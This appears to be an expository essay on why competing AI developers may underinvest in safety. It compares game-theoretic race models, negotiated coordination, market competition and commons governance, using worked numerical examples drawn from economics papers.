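# Negotiated coordination and market competition as ways to secure safety investment by AI developers

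## Why AI developers may spend too little on safety

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable today. These frontier developers compete for customers and investors, and each can gain by releasing a stronger model before the others. Each also decides how much effort to put into making its models less likely to cause harm. For about a decade, researchers have argued that competition can push that effort below the level the developers themselves would prefer. If the researchers are right, an agreement among developers or a common rule might work better than leaving each to decide alone.

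In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made this argument for companies. All three wrote from OpenAI and treated safety as something firms could cooperate on while competing in everything else.

### Who pays for safety and who benefits

Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power or time that a developer gives up to make its systems less likely to cause harm. Some of it appears in a budget, such as spending on testing, cleaning up training data and research on making models reliable. Delay does not appear there, but a developer that holds back a finished model for two more months of tests loses two months of sales and perhaps its place as first on the market. These forms of investment are hard to convert into a common unit. A company can hire more safety researchers while it cuts the weeks it allows for testing, so a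 figure for one is a poor guide to the other.

The developer recovers part of this cost because customers pay more for a product they trust and a safe product brings fewer lawsuits. Askell and colleagues accept that AI companies have these incentives but think they are weaker than in most industries. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and its makers have trouble measuring this too. Many of the people a failure would hurt are not customers, just as a faulty brake endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of one party's action that falls on others and that the party does not take into account. Liability law can make a company take such harm into account, but only up to the amount the company can pay, so the largest disasters weigh too little in its decisions.

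Suppose a month of extra testing costs a developer 10 million dollars and lowers the expected damage from its model by 30 million, of which the developer itself would have borne 6 million. The testing has a net benefit to society of 20 million, but the developer loses 4 million by doing it.

Some of the remaining 24 million may go to rivals. An accident at one company can bring distrust or strict regulation on all of them, so each gains when the others are careful. A published method for making models more reliable helps everyone who reads it. Such benefits are a public good, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for the rest and nobody can exclude those who did not contribute. This encourages free-riding, or benefiting from others' contributions without making any. Some safety work, such as a test that finds a bug in a company's own product, mostly helps the company that does it.

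Racing makes the shortfall worse. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals become less likely to finish first, which gives them a reason to cut as well. Askell and colleagues note that this happens only if being first is worth a fair amount. Often it is not, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies also benefit from getting to market quickly, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation Askell and colleagues give is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

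### Two developers, 5 percent or 25 percent

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, each choose whether to give 5 or 25 percent of their computing power to safety, without knowing the other's choice. OpenAI used the same measure when it promised one safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, a promise it reportedly did not keep (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The payoffs below list A's first and cover everything each developer cares about, including profit, reputation and its own share of any disaster.

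| | B gives 25% | B gives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A gives 25% | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A gives 5% | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B gives 25 percent to safety, A gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and 4 by giving 5 percent. If B gives 5 percent, A gets 1 by giving 25 percent and 2 by giving 5 percent. A therefore gains 1 by choosing the lower figure, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both give 5 percent and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both gave 25 percent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a stark form of collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would.

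Promises alone do not help here. Suppose A and B both pledge 25 percent and each believes the other. Each would still do best by choosing 5 percent.

The game changes if the payoff for undercutting a careful rival falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. This might happen because customers drop careless suppliers, or because a lead lasts only a few weeks. If B gives 25 percent to safety, A now gets 3 by matching and 2.5 by undercutting, so A matches. Once both give 25 percent, neither gains by changing its share. But both giving 5 percent is also stable, since a developer that raises its share alone falls from 2 to 1. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

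If A thinks B will give 25 percent with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from giving 25 percent and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from giving 5 percent. Giving 25 percent is therefore the better bet only if A is more than two-thirds confident that B will do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving 5 percent has the higher expected payoff at every value of *p*.

The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by fining any developer that gives only 5 percent. The fine must be more than 1. A fine of a half changes nothing, because 3.5 is still more than 3 and 1.5 is still more than 1. In the assurance game, no fine is necessary, but each developer needs good evidence that the other is at 25 percent, which might come from published figures or outside inspectors. A fine of a half would still help, since it lowers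 the required trust from two thirds to one third. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the assurance game, but not the reverse. Someone who does not know which game the developers are playing therefore has a reason to prefer enforcement, though it needs an enforcer with power over them.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues derived five factors from a table of this kind, one for trust and one for each of the four payoffs. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), illustrates most of them with examples from other industries.

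| Factor | What it means | In the example | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | More confidence that the other will cooperate | *p* goes up | Publishing the resources spent on safety |
| Shared Upside | Mutual care is worth more | 3 goes up | Events where risk staff from different firms trade methods |
| Low Exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 1 goes up | EU limits on lead solder: a maker that ignored them could not sell there, so it did little harm to those that complied |
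| Low Advantage | Undercutting a careful rival gains less | 4 goes down | USB connectors: a non-standard plug fits almost nothing |
| Shared Downside | Mutual carelessness is worth less | 2 goes down | The US nuclear industry founded its own inspectorate after the Three Mile Island accident |

In the assurance game above, changing any one of the four payoffs by half a point in the direction shown lowers the required trust from two thirds to one half. The factors also reinforce one another, because a developer that sees its rival's incentives improve has more reason to trust it. When one developer visibly trusts or distrusts another, the other becomes more likely to do the same.

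The nuclear industry is the best case of an industry policing itself, but it is weaker evidence for pure self-regulation if its success depended on government enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare its inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which observers generally consider less successful. They suggest that the institute may have done better because of its arrangement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

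### Which game describes the race

Askell and colleagues left open whether AI development would produce a collective action problem and how bad it would be. Later writers have made firmer claims, mostly about states (usually the United States and China) and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at practically all mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. They then argue that supporters of racing underrate its dangers and overrate the prize, and revise the payoffs to 3, 3, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, racing is no better than restraint against a rival that holds back, but it is still better against a rival that races. Their argument relies more on the claim that a state which holds back makes its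 rival less likely to race.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, challenge the dilemma using its own assumptions. If superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it could provoke a war, and losing control of the system would threaten the winner as well. States that care about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to, which makes the situation an assurance game. They propose verification as the remedy, meaning checks that let others tell whether a party is keeping its commitment.

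RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when a race between countries is a prisoner's dilemma and when mutual caution is stable. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of arriving first. Its expected gain is that increase multiplied by the extra value of being first rather than second. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the shared loss from the added risk, and mutual caution is stable if it is smaller. For example, if acceleration lifts the chance from 50 to 75 percent and being first is worth 8 more than being second, the gain is 2, so mutual caution is stable only when the shared loss is above 2.

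*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to the heads of AI companies as well as to states. If a mutual pause is worth 0, winning with a controllable system 1, and catastrophe −9, then building alone is worth (1 − *q*) − 9*q*, or 1 − 10*q*, where *q* is the probability of catastrophe. Building alone beats pausing together only if *q* is below 10 percent. Above 10 percent, the race is an assurance game. The post cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

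The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. One commenter replied that the head of a winning project might expect to live enormously longer as a result, and the author granted that company heads may well think so. If winning is as good as catastrophe is bad, the threshold rises from 10 to 50 percent. Even above the threshold, each side would pause only if it were sure enough that the other was pausing. With the essay's payoffs, it would have to be about 81 percent sure at a 12 percent risk, and about 44 percent sure at a 20 percent risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a more hopeful calculation for states. If the risk is at least 10 percent and winning is worth at most one and a half times as much as keeping an agreement, a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of winning to justify breaking the agreement.

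*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) replies directly to the RAND model with a harder objection. A catastrophe that ruins everyone harms a developer equally whether it or its rival causes it. The harm therefore does not affect a developer's choice between deploying now and waiting, and a bigger catastrophe does not slow the race. Tan assumes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. In the two-developer example, this means looking only at the column where B gives 5 percent, and there A should give 5 percent in both games. Tan's result thus describes the bad outcome that players in the assurance game have to escape, and does not refute that game. It also assumes that one party's restraint does not lower the total risk, which is doubtful if two careless developers are more dangerous than one.

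Which game developers face depends on the payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about two states, finds four possible situations: both pause willingly, both race, the leader pauses but the state behind does not, or the two face an assurance game. The prisoner's dilemma covers only some of the cases in which both race. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each in a round and two safe players only 1, so both prefer that both play unsafe, which game theorists call Deadlock. The game becomes a dilemma only because risk builds up over the whole race. Two safe players expect 59 in total, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so the safe pair does better once the chance of disaster passes about 13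 percent.

For companies, the main uncertainty is how much they would gain by getting ahead. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy each advance, and that the top developers change places on the leaderboards month by month. They are disputing the idea of a race with China, but if they are right about the market, a developer gains little by spending less on safety than a careful rival, and the assurance game is the better description. However, close rivals can also overtake one another by spending slightly less on safety, and both Askell and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to cut safety strongest when competitors are nearly level. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and each developer will act on what it believes them to be.

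Developers could accept a level of risk that the public would reject, because the public has less at stake in which company wins. Katja Grace observed in a 2023 essay for Time that most people may care little whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the researchers and investors involved care a great deal.

### Four ways of settling safety investment

Under market competition, each developer sets its own safety investment in response to customers, rivals, investors and liability. In the example, both developers invest 5 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and either 5 or 25 percent in the assurance game, depending on what each expects the other to do.

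Unilateral restraint means that one developer slows down or spends more on safety while its rivals remain free to choose. In both versions of the example, this lowers the careful developer's payoff from 2 to 1 unless the rival follows. But restraint can also be in a developer's own interest. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), profit-seeking firms hold back without any agreement when the danger to their own future profits is great enough. They do this by pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

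In negotiated coordination, developers agree on their safety investments, or on rules for setting them, before they act. Talks can build the trust that developers lack in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they must also establish penalties.

A common rule is a limit or minimum that binds every developer, whether the developers agreed on it or a government imposed it. A 25 percent minimum that everyone obeys removes both the 4 and the 1 from the table. Of these arrangements, only a common rule could raise spending in a Deadlock, and a government would have to impose it, because the developers prefer to be careless together and have nothing to negotiate about.

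## The case for negotiating investment decisions and the case for leaving them to the market

Economists argued about how firms should decide on investments, mostly in factories and power stations, long before the question came up for AI safety. To see what their arguments imply for safety, suppose four developers can each pay for one safety project next year. Four problems need work: detecting models that deceive their testers, keeping AI agents within their permissions, stopping models from helping to make weapons, and protecting models from theft. The developers could divide the problems among themselves, or each could choose alone and perhaps duplicate another's work.

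### Settling investments before anyone makes them

In *Democracy and Economic Planning* (1988), the British economist Pat Devine proposed a socialist economy in which investments would be negotiated, without Soviet-style commands. His proposal relies on a distinction between market exchange and market forces, which he restates in an extract on P2P Foundation's *Participatory Planning Through Negotiated Coordination*. Market exchange is the sale and purchase of what existing capacity produces. Market forces are the process by which capacity changes as firms separately decide to invest or close plants. Devine keeps market exchange but replaces market forces with what he calls negotiated coordination. A bakery would still sell bread for money, but a negotiating body would decide whether to build a second bakery.

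Each industry has such a body, and all its production units take part. Every unit also has a governing board with seats for workers, their unions, customers, suppliers and the community, which is represented by interest and activist groups (Legault and Tremblay-Pepin, 2021). The board sets the general direction, and the workers run daily operations. Above the units, a planning commission draws up national investment plans, and an elected assembly considers them.

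Devine wants these talks to happen before firms invest because one firm's investment affects the return on another's. If five firms each build a steelworks when there is only enough demand for one, they discover the excess only when prices fall and plants close, after the money has been spent. Negotiators could have agreed to build only one. In the AI example, the four developers would meet with their customers, their staff and representatives of the public, and assign each problem to one company. They would also discuss how fast the industry should change, so pacing would be an ordinary agenda item.

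G. B. Richardson, an Oxford economist, raised a similar concern without relying on socialist premises. In *Information and Investment* (1960), he pointed out that the profit from a new plant depends on how many rivals build one too. If every firm can see and exploit the same opportunity, none of them knows whether to go ahead. Foss (1996), in *Austrian and Post-Marshallian Economics*, quotes Richardson's phrase for this, "a profit opportunity for no one in particular". Firms can't solve the problem by guessing what rivals will do, because each rival's plan depends on its own guess about everyone else. The industry may therefore build far too much or hardly anything.

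Real industries usually avoid this, and Richardson explained why. According to the summary of his chapter on rivals in the blog post *Information and Investment #1* (2018), some firms hear of an opportunity earlier than others, no firm can borrow without limit, and loyal customers stay with their usual supplier. Economists call these imperfections of competition, but they also make rivals easier to predict. Foss adds price agreements and cartels, which can harm customers while steadying investment.

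If the four AI developers each chose a problem at random, they would cover all four problems only about 9 percent of the time, and on average 1.3 problems would get no work. These gaps would arise because the developers don't know one another's plans. Negotiation is one way to share that information, but each developer could also publish its research plans and let the others adjust.

Richardson (1972) later distinguished three ways of coordinating activities in *The Organisation of Industry*: direction inside one firm, co-operation between firms that match their plans in advance, and market transactions. A brickmaker can rely on the market because it has many customers, and changes in their demand roughly cancel out. But a firm that makes brakes for one particular car has to agree quantities and designs with the carmaker in advance. A shared test for dangerous knowledge is more like the brake,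 because it has to suit the models of all four developers.

Richardson also observed that technology is rarely just information, because much of it is skill and experience. A company that supplies a process to another usually also has to supply drawings, tools and continuing help. Developers that divided up safety research would likewise have to lend one another engineers, and publishing papers might not be enough.

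Coordination can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. The British government's National Plan of 1965 projected fast economic growth. Foss recounts that the electricity authorities ordered generating equipment to match the projections and ended up with far too much. When Richardson studied the equipment makers in 1969, they could hardly make a profit. Independent buyers might have made mistakes too, but probably not all in the same direction.

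### What a committee cannot know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the classic argument for leaving investment decisions to the market. Much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which shipment is late. This knowledge is spread across many people and changes daily. A central board would have to rely on statistics that group together things that differ in location or quality, though those differences may matter a great deal for a particular decision. Hayek therefore wanted the people who know the circumstances to decide, using prices to take account of the rest of the economy. For example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize on it without having to know why it is scarce.

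An engineer at one of the four developers may know that a promising monitoring method keeps failing on the company's newest model, while a joint body that assigned research projects might never hear of it. This is a good reason to let developers choose how they do safety work, but a much weaker reason to let them choose how much they do, because harm to bystanders has no price to guide that choice.

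Richardson (1998), in *Production, Planning and Prices*, argued that today's prices are a guide to investment only if conditions will be much the same when the product goes on sale. He thought that uncertainty also limits planning. AI changes within months, which weakens the case for both relying on prices and making detailed plans.

Devine accepted that much knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to put it fully into words. He and Fikret Adaman replied that the people who hold such knowledge would sit on the negotiating bodies, and that cooperation would help them articulate it. Hodgson (2004), in *The Limits to Participatory Planning*, answered that nobody can fully articulate tacit knowledge, so a committee cannot lay it out for discussion. Hodgson seems right, but he also grants that everyone makes use of tacit knowledge in some sense. An experienced engineer can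 vote on a hunch, but the other members are competitors and would find it hard to trust a judgment they cannot check.

Hodgson also objects that Devine's distinction between using existing capacity and investing breaks down in practice. Replacing a worn-out lathe with a slightly better model could count as either. If it counts as investment, a committee has to approve it, and committees would end up having to approve almost every decision. Adaman and Devine pointed to large corporations, where headquarters decides on major investments and the divisions handle minor ones. Hodgson replied that historical research on General Motors, the standard example, found no such clear division. AI developers would have similar trouble classifying the retraining of an existing model on more computing power.

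David Laibman, who favors planning, warns of endless debate in a critique that P2P Foundation reproduces, and recalls the old charge that socialism leaves people "not enough free evenings". These objections are strong against a plan to run a whole economy by committee, but weaker against a plan for four companies to agree on four research projects a year.

### Duplicating or dividing safety research

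Hodgson also defends markets because they let people try things that most others think will fail. When engineers in Manchester developed an early electronic computer in the 1940s, most experts thought the whole country would need only one. Inventors with odd ideas can approach many independent backers in a market, though many inventors still find none. Hodgson expects them to find it harder to get support if they need approval from a single system of committees, because most people prefer what is familiar.

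How much this matters for safety research depends on whether overlapping teams would use the same methods. Suppose each project has a 30 percent chance of solving its problem, different methods succeed or fail independently, and the developers share all results.

| What the four developers do | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| Each takes a different problem | 1.20 |
| Each picks at random, and those that overlap use different methods | 1.07 |
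| Each picks at random, and those that overlap use the same method | 0.82 |
| All work on one problem by different methods | 0.76 |
| All work on one problem by the same method | 0.30 |

If overlapping teams would use the same method, dividing the problems among them raises the average by almost half, from 0.82 to 1.20. If they would use different methods, dividing the problems adds only about an eighth, because the duplicated work also improves the chance of success. If solving one problem is worth at least about twice as much as solving any other, putting all four teams on it with different methods is better than giving one team to each problem.

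Sharing results makes a bigger difference than dividing the work. A developer that can use only its own results has 0.3 solutions on average, whatever its rivals do. Sharing raises this to 1.07 when the developers choose problems at random and use different methods, and dividing the problems then adds another 0.13. The developers could get most of the benefit by agreeing to publish, without negotiating over who studies what.

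The numbers are invented, and real projects differ in cost and difficulty. Methods are also less independent than assumed in the table, since researchers read the same papers and move between companies. But an agreement can still preserve variety. It could assign problems and let developers choose their methods, or fund different methods for the problem everyone considers most urgent.

### Bargaining when the public is absent

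Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) contains a more general argument for private negotiation. If the parties can bargain cheaply and the law is clear about who has which rights, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. Coase's example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbor's crops. If a fence costs less than the damage, the rancher and the neighbor will agree to build one, and the law determines only who pays for it.

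In the earlier example, an extra month of testing left the developer 4 million dollars worse off and spared others 24 million in expected damage. Suppose those others are all members of the public. If the developer has no duty to test, the public could pay it 5 million to do so. The developer would then gain 1 million and the public 19 million. If the developer instead had to compensate everyone for all the damage, it would also test, without being asked, because the testing costs less than the damage it prevents.

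In practice the public cannot make this deal. A benefit of 24 million dollars spread over 240 million people is 10 cents each, and nobody will negotiate over 10 cents. Most people would also free-ride rather than pay. Many of those at risk do not know it, and some may not have been born yet. Coase did not expect bargaining to work in such cases. He thought government regulation might do better where many people suffer, and gave smoke as an example.

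Four developers, however, can bargain with one another quite easily. Suppose 3 million of the 24 million goes to the three rivals, 1 million each. They would pay at most 3 million for the testing. The developer loses 4 million by doing it, so there is no deal, although society would gain 20 million. If each rival stood to gain 2 million, they could pay up to 6 million and the testing would go ahead. Developers who negotiate only with each other will therefore buy the safety that is worth its cost to them as a group. They might also agree to spend less on safety than they do now, if the savings go to them and the harm to outsiders.

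Devine would deal with this by including the public in the negotiations. Hodgson asks who would take part. Devine and Adaman want everyone affected by a decision to help make it, but that could include a neighbor who loses a parking space when somebody starts working from home. A frontier model could affect most of the world, so some body has to represent those people. A government is the obvious candidate, but it may also want its own country's companies to win.

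### Ostrom's third position

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that managed a shared resource without selling it off or handing it to the state. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how such groups managed fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures, in some cases for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred any citizen from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke it and kept half of each fine. Ostrom identified eight conditions that the long-lived arrangements tended to share.

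| Condition | For four developers sharing safety research |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who belongs and what they share | Easy with four members, harder when newcomers catch up |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | Larger developers contribute more |
| Members can help change the rules | All four vote, but the public does not |
| Monitors who are members or answer to them | Inspectors check staffing and computing records |
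| Penalties that start small and grow | A warning first, then loss of access to shared results |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | An arbitrator who understands the research |
| Government respects the members' right to organize | Competition authorities permit the arrangement |
| Layers of organization for larger systems | Company, national and international bodies |

Developers compete fiercely, but they meet several of these conditions easily because there are few of them, they know one another, and they expect to deal with each other for years. Monitoring them is harder than monitoring a shared pasture, where anyone can count the cows, because a company can relabel ordinary product work as safety research. The penalty in the table also has a drawback. A developer that loses access to shared safety results will release more dangerous models, and an accident with one of them would hurt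 the members that imposed the penalty. Whether members would stay in such an arrangement depends on what each could gain by leaving.

The villagers of Törbel also had a direct stake in preventing overgrazing, because they ate the cheese their pasture produced. American nuclear operators had a similar stake in safety after Three Mile Island, since another accident at any plant could have hurt them all. AI developers have this kind of reason to prevent a disaster that would discredit them all, but much less reason to prevent harms that fall on outsiders a little at a time or that nobody can trace to a particular model.

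## Economic models of safety spending under competition

Without an agreement, each developer has to choose its safety spending by guessing what the others will do. Researchers have built formal models of that choice, which specify the players, their options and what each player gains or loses. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. The results differ on whether competition harms safety, largely because the models differ on who bears the losses from an accident.

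### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presented an early and influential model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

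A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind which team builds it, and at *e* = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so each team chooses that safety level, or full safety if the figure is above 1. With two teams and *μ* = *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent.

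Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to a case where skill matters more (*μ* = 2) and enmity is still 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

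In the Oxford model, "Racing to the Precipice", a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, and its safety level is then its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. Askell and colleagues recommended that developers publish what they spend on safety, because this builds trust. Their recommendation is compatible with the Oxford result, which is about knowing how capable rivals are. But a developer that opens its work to inspectors may reveal its capabilities along with its safety spending.

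Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Lower enmity always helps. In the first example, halving enmity cuts the two teams' chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

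The model includes no customers, no courts and no prize for second place. It also assumes that any reduction in safety brings a team closer to winning. These assumptions fit a race to a single breakthrough much better than they fit companies that release a new model every few months.

### Why more firms can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed.

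An example with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Firms split a fixed pool of resources equally. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. The chance of disaster is the fraction of the winner's resources that went into speed. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the other firms 0, while a disaster gives every firm -1.

| Number of firms | Share of resources spent on speed, and chance of disaster | What each firm expects |
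|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

A firm's haste causes a disaster only if that firm wins. When the number of firms rises from two to four, each firm's chance of winning drops from a half to a quarter, so the expected harm from its own haste halves. The benefit of a little more speed falls by only a quarter, because the firm can take some chance of winning from more rivals. Each firm therefore moves resources from safety to speed.

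The example also has a critical number of firms, which is three. With four, every firm expects to lose from the arrival of AGI and would be better off if nobody built it. They race anyway, because a firm that drops out while the other three continue gives up its chance of winning but still faces a 27 percent chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff from −0.09 to −0.27. If all four agreed to spend only 10 percent on speed, each would expect a gain of about 0.13. The critical number depends on the payoffs, and would be four if each firm's loss from a disaster were half as large.

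Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues prove that such a cutoff exists in their own model. In an article by their university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda gives the same reason for racing above the cutoff, which is that staying out of the race offers no protection. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this could explain why some company heads ask for regulation while they invest billions in going faster, because a rule that slows everyone would make their own firms better off.

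Tan finds similar behavior in a model of investment under uncertainty. Over a range of conditions Tan calls the "suicide region", firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. Both results require a large prize for the winner and a catastrophe that nobody can escape by staying out.

The cutoff also affects what governments should do about computing power and other resources. Giving every firm more always brings AGI sooner. But according to UChicago Harris, when there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms can put more into both safety and capability. Above the cutoff, extra resources raise the danger. A cap on computing power might therefore reduce safety in an industry of two firms but improve it in an industry of ten. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a publicly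 funded developer that puts safety first also helps, because private rivals respond by becoming more cautious.

Unilateral restraint works better here than in a prisoner's dilemma. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may gain. The firm must be unable to drop this commitment quietly, because it would be tempted to speed up again once the others had slowed.

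These models treat the race as one decision about effort. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose their speed at every moment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates impatience, harm to others and the contest for first place as reasons to race.

### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

For a company with a finished model, investing in safety often means delaying release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two equally strong firms that can each release a model now or test it for a period first. Early release reveals whether the model is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm can withdraw it but must pay damages for the harm already done. The first firm to release a safe model keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

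For example, suppose a safe model earns 100 million dollars in each of two periods if its maker has the market to itself. Each model has a 40 percent chance of being unsafe, which would cost its maker 175 million in damages. Tests catch every unsafe model. A firm that releases early and alone then expects to make 60 million and lose 70 million in the first period, a net loss of 10 million. But if both models turn out to be safe, its head start lets it keep 75 percent of the market in the second period instead of 50, which is worth 25 million.

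If the two models are identical, there is a 60 percent chance that both are safe, so the head start is worth 15 million on average. That is more than 10 million, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Together they would make 10 million more if both waited. This is a simple race to the bottom, which the firms themselves would pay to avoid.

If the two models have nothing in common, the probability that both are safe is only 36 percent, and the head start is worth 9 million. In this case, neither firm would go first. But if one firm expects the other to release early, releasing early too would split both the market and the damages, reducing its own loss to 5 million. Because the head start is worth more than that, the firm also releases early. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. It is an assurance game, in which talks might be enough to keep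 both firms waiting.

Firms are more likely to race when their technology is similar, because when one firm's model is safe, a rival's tends to be safe too, and each then has a competitor to get ahead of. Choi and colleagues consider similar technology realistic, since many AI products are adapted from the same few underlying models. They also expect a head start to give a firm a large advantage, because users' questions help improve a model, a good model helps its makers build the next one, and customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch. Arbel and Tokson, who think rivals quickly copy each advance, would expect a smaller advantage.

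Competition can also make firms wait when they would earn more in total if one went first. In one example, two firms have identical models with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, damages are 100 million, tests catch three quarters of unsafe models, and a head start leaves the first firm with only 55 percent of the market. The firm that goes first expects to earn 2 million, while the one that follows expects 18 million because it learns from the first whether their shared technology is safe. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each expects about 7 million. So both wait, and together they expect about 14 million instead of the 20 million they would expect if one went first.

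This is free-riding on a rival's experiment. Choi and colleagues call it a distortion because it lowers the firms' joint profit, but it may benefit the public. They find that when the possible harm to society is large, it is usually best for neither firm to release early. Learning from a rival's mistakes also works only if the rival can undo them, which is possible with a chatbot that the company can switch off but not with a model that others have already copied.

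Higher risk discourages early release in this model. As the chance of an unsafe model rises, the firms go from racing to waiting for each other, and finally to waiting whatever their rivals do. In the AGI race example, a firm that stayed out still suffered from a rival's catastrophe, so danger gave it little reason to hold back, but here a firm that waits pays no damages. Whether fear of an accident restrains a developer depends on how much of the harm it can avoid by being careful itself.

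### When safety wins customers

Firms that pay for their own accidents may compete on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several others that use it in competing products, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. The agencies then add their own safety training and compete for customers.

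An agency loses money when its chatbot gives bad legal advice or insults someone, through fines or a damaged reputation. Its cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^*β*

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, *N* is the effective amount of safety-training data, and *β* is how quickly more data reduces accidents. If *β* is 0.5, four times as much data halves the second term. *N* is the agency's own data plus a discounted amount for the provider's, because general data is less useful to an agency than examples from its own business. With a typical discount, 10,000 of the provider's examples might count as 100 of the agency's. But the provider's examples help every agency at once.

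An agency that reduces its accident costs can sell more and take customers from its rivals. It doesn't account for the profit they lose, so it spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. In Tsoy's formulas, if four agencies sell fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), a cost saving is worth three times as much to the agency that makes it as to the industry. With *β* at 0.5, each agency then aims for about twice as much safety data as would maximize the industry's profit.

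This reverses the usual argument for negotiation. If these agencies cared only about profit and could set their safety spending jointly, they would cut it by half. Customers and regulators would therefore have good reason to stop them from negotiating.

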